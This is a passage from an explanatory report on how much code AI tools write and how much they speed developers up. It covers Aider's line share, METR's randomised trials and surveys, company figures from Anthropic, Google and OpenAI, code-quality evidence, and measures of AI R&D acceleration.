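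| AI removes all the coding time | 1.43 |
| Coding takes 50% of the time | 1.79 |
| AI also removes a fifth of all other work | 1.68 |
| Checking AI's code adds 10% of the original total time | 1.20 |

The fourth row matters because AI can also help with design, testing and debugging. Aider's FAQ, for example, explains how to have a model look for bugs in a proposed change. This kind of help may add no lines of code, so Aider's share could understate how useful the tool is.

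Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models and studies their effects, models what happens when people respond to cheaper code by writing more of it. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else:

Output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

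Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If β is 50% and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output. If β is 30%, the result is 1.87 times, still above the maximum of 1.43 under Amdahl's law.

The difference comes from whether extra code is useful on its own. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work. Kwa shows that if this were strictly true and coding had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code has some value without a matching increase in other work, unless people are producing a lot of code they don't need.

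Kwa takes that possibility seriously, along with the chance that AI uses more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

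Wordy code would inflate Aider's share too. If Aider writes 1.83 lines for every line a person would write (Kwa's rough midpoint), 88% of the lines is about 80% of the work.

Aider's share also can't be put into Kwa's formula, because it doesn't measure how much total output has grown. A release would have a share of 88% if Gauthier typed as many lines as he would have without Aider and Aider's lines made the release more than eight times as large. It would have the same share if the release were no larger and he typed 12% as many lines.

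### Trials of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial, in which 16 developers were given 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which was mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

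The trial covered February to June 2025, when Aider's share twice reached 92% and Aider supported the Claude models used in the trial. So a high share and a slowdown could in principle occur together. But the trial doesn't show that Aider slowed Gauthier down, because he built the tool and had used it for two years, while the developers in the trial had only moderate experience with AI.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

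METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Even 12% is modest, but it excludes the tasks that developers never submitted.

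The newest experiment avoids that problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI. It does suggest that a new model can make a large difference to the same kind of work, and the model is the part of the loop that Aider doesn't control.

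Surveys give higher numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026, the median reported speed-up was 3x, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR suggests that AI leads people to take on quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard their project hardly needs. Such tasks would also raise Aider's share. The survey answers are self-reports, and the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up.

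### Later figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

By 2026, the companies that make the models were publishing similar percentages for their own code.

| Code | AI's share | What the figure covers | Can outsiders recount it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider v0.86.0, August 2025 | 88% | New source-code lines in a release | Yes |
| Anthropic's codebase, May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude | No |
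| Claude Code, June 2026 | 100% | A statement by the head of the product | No |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | No |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the clearest account of how a company measures its share of AI-written code. Its figure covers lines merged into production code. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, came out in February 2025. Anthropic considers its figure conservative because its system misses some of Claude's work, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. Company leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experiments. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* asked the company to explain exactly what it measures and how. The newer account explains some of this, but outsiders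 still can't check the number.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said it was "100% written by Claude Code" and that he had not written a line by hand for about eight months (Fortune, 2026). He did not explain in that remark how he counted. As with a high share for Aider, people could still have chosen and checked all the work.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. The figure had been 25% in 2024 and 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites the 75% alongside Microsoft's 20–30% for some repositories, but cautions that the two are not the same measurement. The same caution applies to ranking Google below Aider.

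OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a closer parallel to Aider because its repository is public. Epoch AI studied 41 of its main contributors and asked three language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI. By those estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that figure is based on only 101 working days. The rise from 1% in late 2025 to 5% in early 2026 is firmer evidence.

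This measure reflects effort better than a line count does, since a long but mechanical change should get a low estimate. But it gives only an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The three estimates also varied, with the highest 2.5 times the lowest for a typical change.

### Whether the code is good

Aider's share counts a line that causes a bug the same as a line that fixes one. Someone had to accept each line into a release, but that is a weak test of quality.

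Passing automatic tests doesn't make code good enough to merge either. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real bug reports from open-source projects. Newer models may do better, and in normal use a person can ask for corrections, as Gauthier can with Aider.

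*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams as they adopted AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per accepted change had grown several times faster than those gains. There was no control group, so other changes at these companies may have contributed. If AI is the main cause, teams later spend part of the time they save writing code on reviewing and repairing it.

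Anthropic describes a similar bottleneck in its own code reviews. But it also reports that many of its staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Those staff may be biased because they work on the product, though they also have to maintain the code.

A better test than opinion would be to compare the lines that Aider and Gauthier wrote for the same release, using git blame on Aider's history to count how many of each survived a year later and how many were removed in bug fixes.

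### Measuring progress instead of lines

*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and recommends others, including the time from request to delivery and the number of defects. For companies that build AI models, a more direct measure is how fast the models improve.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders normally can't see. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the assessment addresses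 the claim about speed, which a count of Aider's lines can't do.

Anthropic is also closer to a full loop than Aider is, because it makes both the harness and the model, so Claude can write code that helps train the next Claude. In one Anthropic experiment, a group of agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

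Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about a system that can design and build its own successor. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and thought, though it was uncertain, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.
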